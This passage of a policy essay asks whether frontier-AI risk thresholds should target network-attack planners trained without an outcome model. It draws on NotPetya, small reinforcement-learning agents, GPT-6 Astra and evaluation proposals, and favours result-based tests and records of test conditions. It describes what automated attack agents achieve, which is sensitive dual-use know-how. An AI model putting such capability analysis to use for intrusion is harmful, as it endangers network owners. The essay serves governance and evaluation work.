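Attacks with known exploits can reach the lower figure. Karnofsky cites a damage estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya, the 2017 attack that spread through company networks largely using two tools. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind one of them, EternalBlue, about three months earlier. Public exploits alone are therefore not a reason to dismiss a planner. But NotPetya spread automatically without a trained planner, so it is better evidence for the danger of unpatched machines than for the value of planning.

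Karnofsky also gives a reason to take planning seriously. He writes that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities does not clearly pose a major risk on its own, because a damaging attack needs much more than an exploit. His broader cyber tripwire is AI that could raise a moderately resourced state's technical operations to the standard of the top intelligence services. Attack planning is one of many skills that would contribute to this. His narrower tripwire is AI that dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable new vulnerabilities and exploits. A planner with a fixed list cannot do this.

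### A method or a result

If a reinforcement-learning agent and a planner with a full outcome model carry out the same attack, the victim suffers the same loss, but a threshold for learning without an outcome model would apply only to the agent.

One argument for the threshold is that a training method is easier to check than a result. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses, and that this makes them useful for regulation. The training method is easier still to establish, because developers can look it up in their own records. But the method may not produce the capability, and the capability may not lead to harm. Training by trial and error has produced some agents that captured networks of 40 simulated machines and others that failed when only the addresses changed.

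A threshold that names a method also doesn't specify how well the system must perform. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic's policy for not putting numbers on most of its thresholds, and recommends that risk indicators match the tests developers run. A threshold based on a result could do this, for example by requiring a system to gain full control of at least half of a set of unfamiliar networks, using exploits that had been public for at least a month.

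Developers may soon have a chance to settle such wording. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Drawing on Anthropic's separate compliance framework, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* suggests that novelty, persistence and the extent of automation could be important additions to threshold criteria. All three can apply to an attack however its planner was trained.

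### The overbreadth objection

If the threshold were only the ability to learn a network attack without an outcome model, Schwartz's 2018 system would have met it after two minutes of training on a laptop, as would Zennaro and Erdődi's two years later, on a puzzle about a server with one vulnerable port.

If the wording did not require learning, the threshold would include programs with no skill. Schwartz's random agent also had no outcome model, and it nearly always succeeded on one network. Testing on real software would not exclude such programs, because Nguyen's program that tried every action in turn took over both of its target machines every time.

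An old ability can still be dangerous, so the date alone is weak evidence that it is safe. But these examples are plainly harmless, and the threshold would require the same safeguards for them as for a dangerous system. Those safeguards are expensive, as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra showed. Developers who had to apply them to student projects would soon stop taking the threshold seriously.

### A narrower definition

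Supporters of the threshold could reply that the definition only needs tightening. It could require success on unfamiliar networks of real machines without an exploit list. The table adds these requirements one at a time.

| Requirement added | Systems that still qualify |
|---|---|
| Attacks a network without an outcome model | Even an agent that acts at random |
| Learns to attack in far fewer steps than chance would need | Schwartz's agents |
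| Succeeds on networks it has not practised on | The agents of Simon and colleagues, in simulation |
| Does so on several real machines | Language-model agents, but no small trained planner so far |
| Has no exploit list | Language-model agents |

The narrower definition avoids the objection that the threshold is too broad, but deleting "reinforcement learning" from it would not change which systems qualify. The words "without an outcome model" could also be deleted, since they describe language-model agents anyway. The definition would then cover the ability to break into unfamiliar networks without ready-made exploits. That ability may well deserve a threshold, but OpenAI's definitions already cover something close to it.

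Reinforcement learning could still affect when developers test a model. A language model may become better at hacking during a long training run, so it makes sense to repeat the tests afterwards. But this is a reason to test the resulting model, and the tests would be the same if the improvement had come from better data.

A version between these extremes seems more promising. It would keep the exploit list but drop any mention of training, so the threshold would apply to software that, when given current public exploits, can break into unfamiliar real networks while their owners are monitoring them. This would be hard to do, and it would test attack planning separately from exploit creation. No small trained planner has done it in a published test.

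Supporters of a threshold would still need to show that such software gave attackers much that they lacked. Karnofsky proposes giving experts from moderately resourced cyber programmes access to an AI model and challenging them to attack consenting partners. Evaluators could adapt this by comparing similar teams with and without a planner. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest suitable measures, including the time an attack takes, its success rate, the expertise it requires and how easily the attacker can repeat it on other targets. The case for a threshold would be much stronger if a planner let novices do what had required specialists.

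### Combining a planner with a system that creates exploits

Another argument for the threshold, also a reconstruction, is that a planner could become dangerous when combined with a system that creates exploits. Suppose such a system can create the exploit an attack needs half the time, but then completes the rest of the attack only 20% of the time, so it succeeds in 10% of attacks (0.5 × 0.2). If a planner that would score zero when tested alone, without exploits, raises the 20% to 80%, the overall success rate rises to 40%.

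Both parts already exist in some form. CHECKMATE includes a planner, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026) introduces a model trained specifically to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities within limits set by security researchers.

An attack planner might make a model more capable, which is a good reason to test the two together. It is a weak reason to give the planner its own threshold, since OpenAI's Critical level already covers a model together with its tools. A network scanner used alongside the planner doesn't need its own threshold either. Attack planners are publicly available, so evaluators should give the model one during testing if it might help.

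Doing without an outcome model is also a technical handicap when an exploit is newly created. An agent like Schwartz's chooses from a fixed list of actions and has learned nothing about the new one. It would have to practise with the exploit, or at least train on something similar, before it could choose well. A planner with an outcome model needs only a new entry. Whoever created the exploit can write that entry, because they have probably already worked out which software it affects and what access it gives.

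The argument also weakens as language models get better at planning. GPT-6 Astra reached its objective in every completed run on Zero Energy, which leaves little for a separate planner to improve, at least on that network. Weaker models such as Kimi K3 have more room to improve, so a planner that kept one of them on course could matter more than one added to the best closed model.

### Small agents outside the rules

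Most AI safety rules concern large general-purpose models, and small attack planners may escape them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks if a general-purpose model meets the Act's condition for high-impact capabilities (Pistillo and Stix, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, 2024). The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which OpenAI wrote partly to comply with such laws, depends on legal thresholds for computing power. An agent that trains for two minutes on a laptop would fall far below any threshold meant for the largest models.

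OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on those legal thresholds, but it applies only to OpenAI's systems. A specialised model from a large developer may therefore still be covered, and GPT-6 Cyber has its own published safety assessment. The programs left uncovered are mainly small ones whose makers have adopted no safety policy.

A capability threshold would do little to reduce the harm from these agents. The usual safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests, monitoring users and preventing theft of the model, can work when one company controls a system that is expensive to reproduce. Schwartz's simulator is public, and anyone can train a similar agent in minutes, so there is no comparable system to protect. Fixing security flaws promptly and monitoring networks would do more, and both also work against human attackers.

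This reply depends on small agents remaining fairly weak. If they began to succeed on unfamiliar, monitored networks, it is unclear who would be responsible for noticing. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could test the best small planners every year or so on its existing cyber ranges, using an up-to-date exploit list. That would cost far less than extending a regime designed for large models to every student who trains an agent.

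### A threshold, an early warning or a recorded condition

A capability can be useful in evaluations without being a threshold. It could serve as an early warning that prompts closer testing, or evaluators could record it as one of the conditions of a test.

| Role | What happens as a result | How well learning without an outcome model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The developer must strengthen its safeguards | Poorly: it includes harmless agents and excludes equally capable planners |
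| Early warning | Evaluators test the system more closely | Poorly, unless the warning requires success on unfamiliar networks |
| Recorded condition | Readers can interpret and compare scores | Well: it is a fact about how someone trained and tested the agent |

Several proposals recommend warnings well before a threshold. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) describes a "yellow line", beyond which a system needs more rigorous checks because it may be approaching a dangerous level. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a government-led AI project, argues that developers should have to report a capability before it reaches the level where its risks become unacceptable.

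Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a more exact test for choosing warnings. They look for "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that a dangerous one requires. A thief robbing a vault, for instance, needs to know about locks and, before that, to have the coordination to handle tools. Developers would report each one to a government AI institute when they first found it in a model. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) goes further and proposes that standards bodies agree on a common list to replace the thresholds that companies now define in different ways.

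Learning without an outcome model fails this test because automated attacks do not require it. Sarraute's planner attacked real machines using an outcome model. Attack planning in general does better, since a system that cannot decide what to do next is unlikely to take over a large network, but it is not a precursor of every serious cyber capability. The browser and operating system exploits that were central to Astra's Critical designation did not require Astra to find a route through a company network.

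A warning also has to distinguish systems that are likely to become dangerous from those that are not. Suppose that 10% of the systems an institute examines will reach a dangerous level within a year. If 80% of those systems pass a certain test now, and only 20% of the others do, then the probability that a system which passes will become dangerous is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

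That is three times the starting figure and would justify a closer look. If every system passes, the probability stays at 10%, so the institute learns nothing. A test as easy as Schwartz's small networks would probably have this problem. Success on unfamiliar real networks would be far more informative, whether or not the agent had an outcome model.

OpenAI already studies long-range autonomy as a research category, so another warning about planning might add little. Karnofsky similarly left some capabilities off his list because another tripwire seemed a good enough proxy or early sign.

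Passing a warning test should not count as crossing the threshold. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, makes this distinction about Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for language models. It says the benchmark measures a precursor of catastrophic cyber capability but does not directly test, for instance, whether a model can discover the most valuable zero-days. After a planner passed a warning test, evaluators would still need to try it with newer exploits, better-protected machines and an active defender.

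Recording the condition is the least ambitious role and the easiest to defend. Rodriguez and colleagues did something like this when they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, on 50 hacking challenges, of which it solved 11. They reported giving it a goal, details of the environment and instructions for its tools, and limiting it to 30 commands per challenge. Readers who know about the limit can see that the score is a poor guide to what even that model might have done with thousands of commands. OpenAI likewise notes that its published exploit-writing scores for Astra came from the version available to vetted defenders, not the default product.

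A useful record of a network attack would show whether the agent had a map, login details, source code or an exploit list, and how old the exploits were. It would show whether the agent could read an outcome model or had trained in a simulator that contained one, and whether it had practised on the target. It would also include the limit on attempts, whether anyone was defending the network, and which of the model's safeguards were switched off.

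"Without an outcome model" would be one of these entries, and it can mislead on its own. If a report gave only that entry and a 100% success rate, readers couldn't distinguish GPT-6 Astra's result on Zero Energy from that of the agents Nguyen trained on virtual machines. The other entries would show that Nguyen's agents had a list of working exploits and practice on the target, and that Astra had neither.
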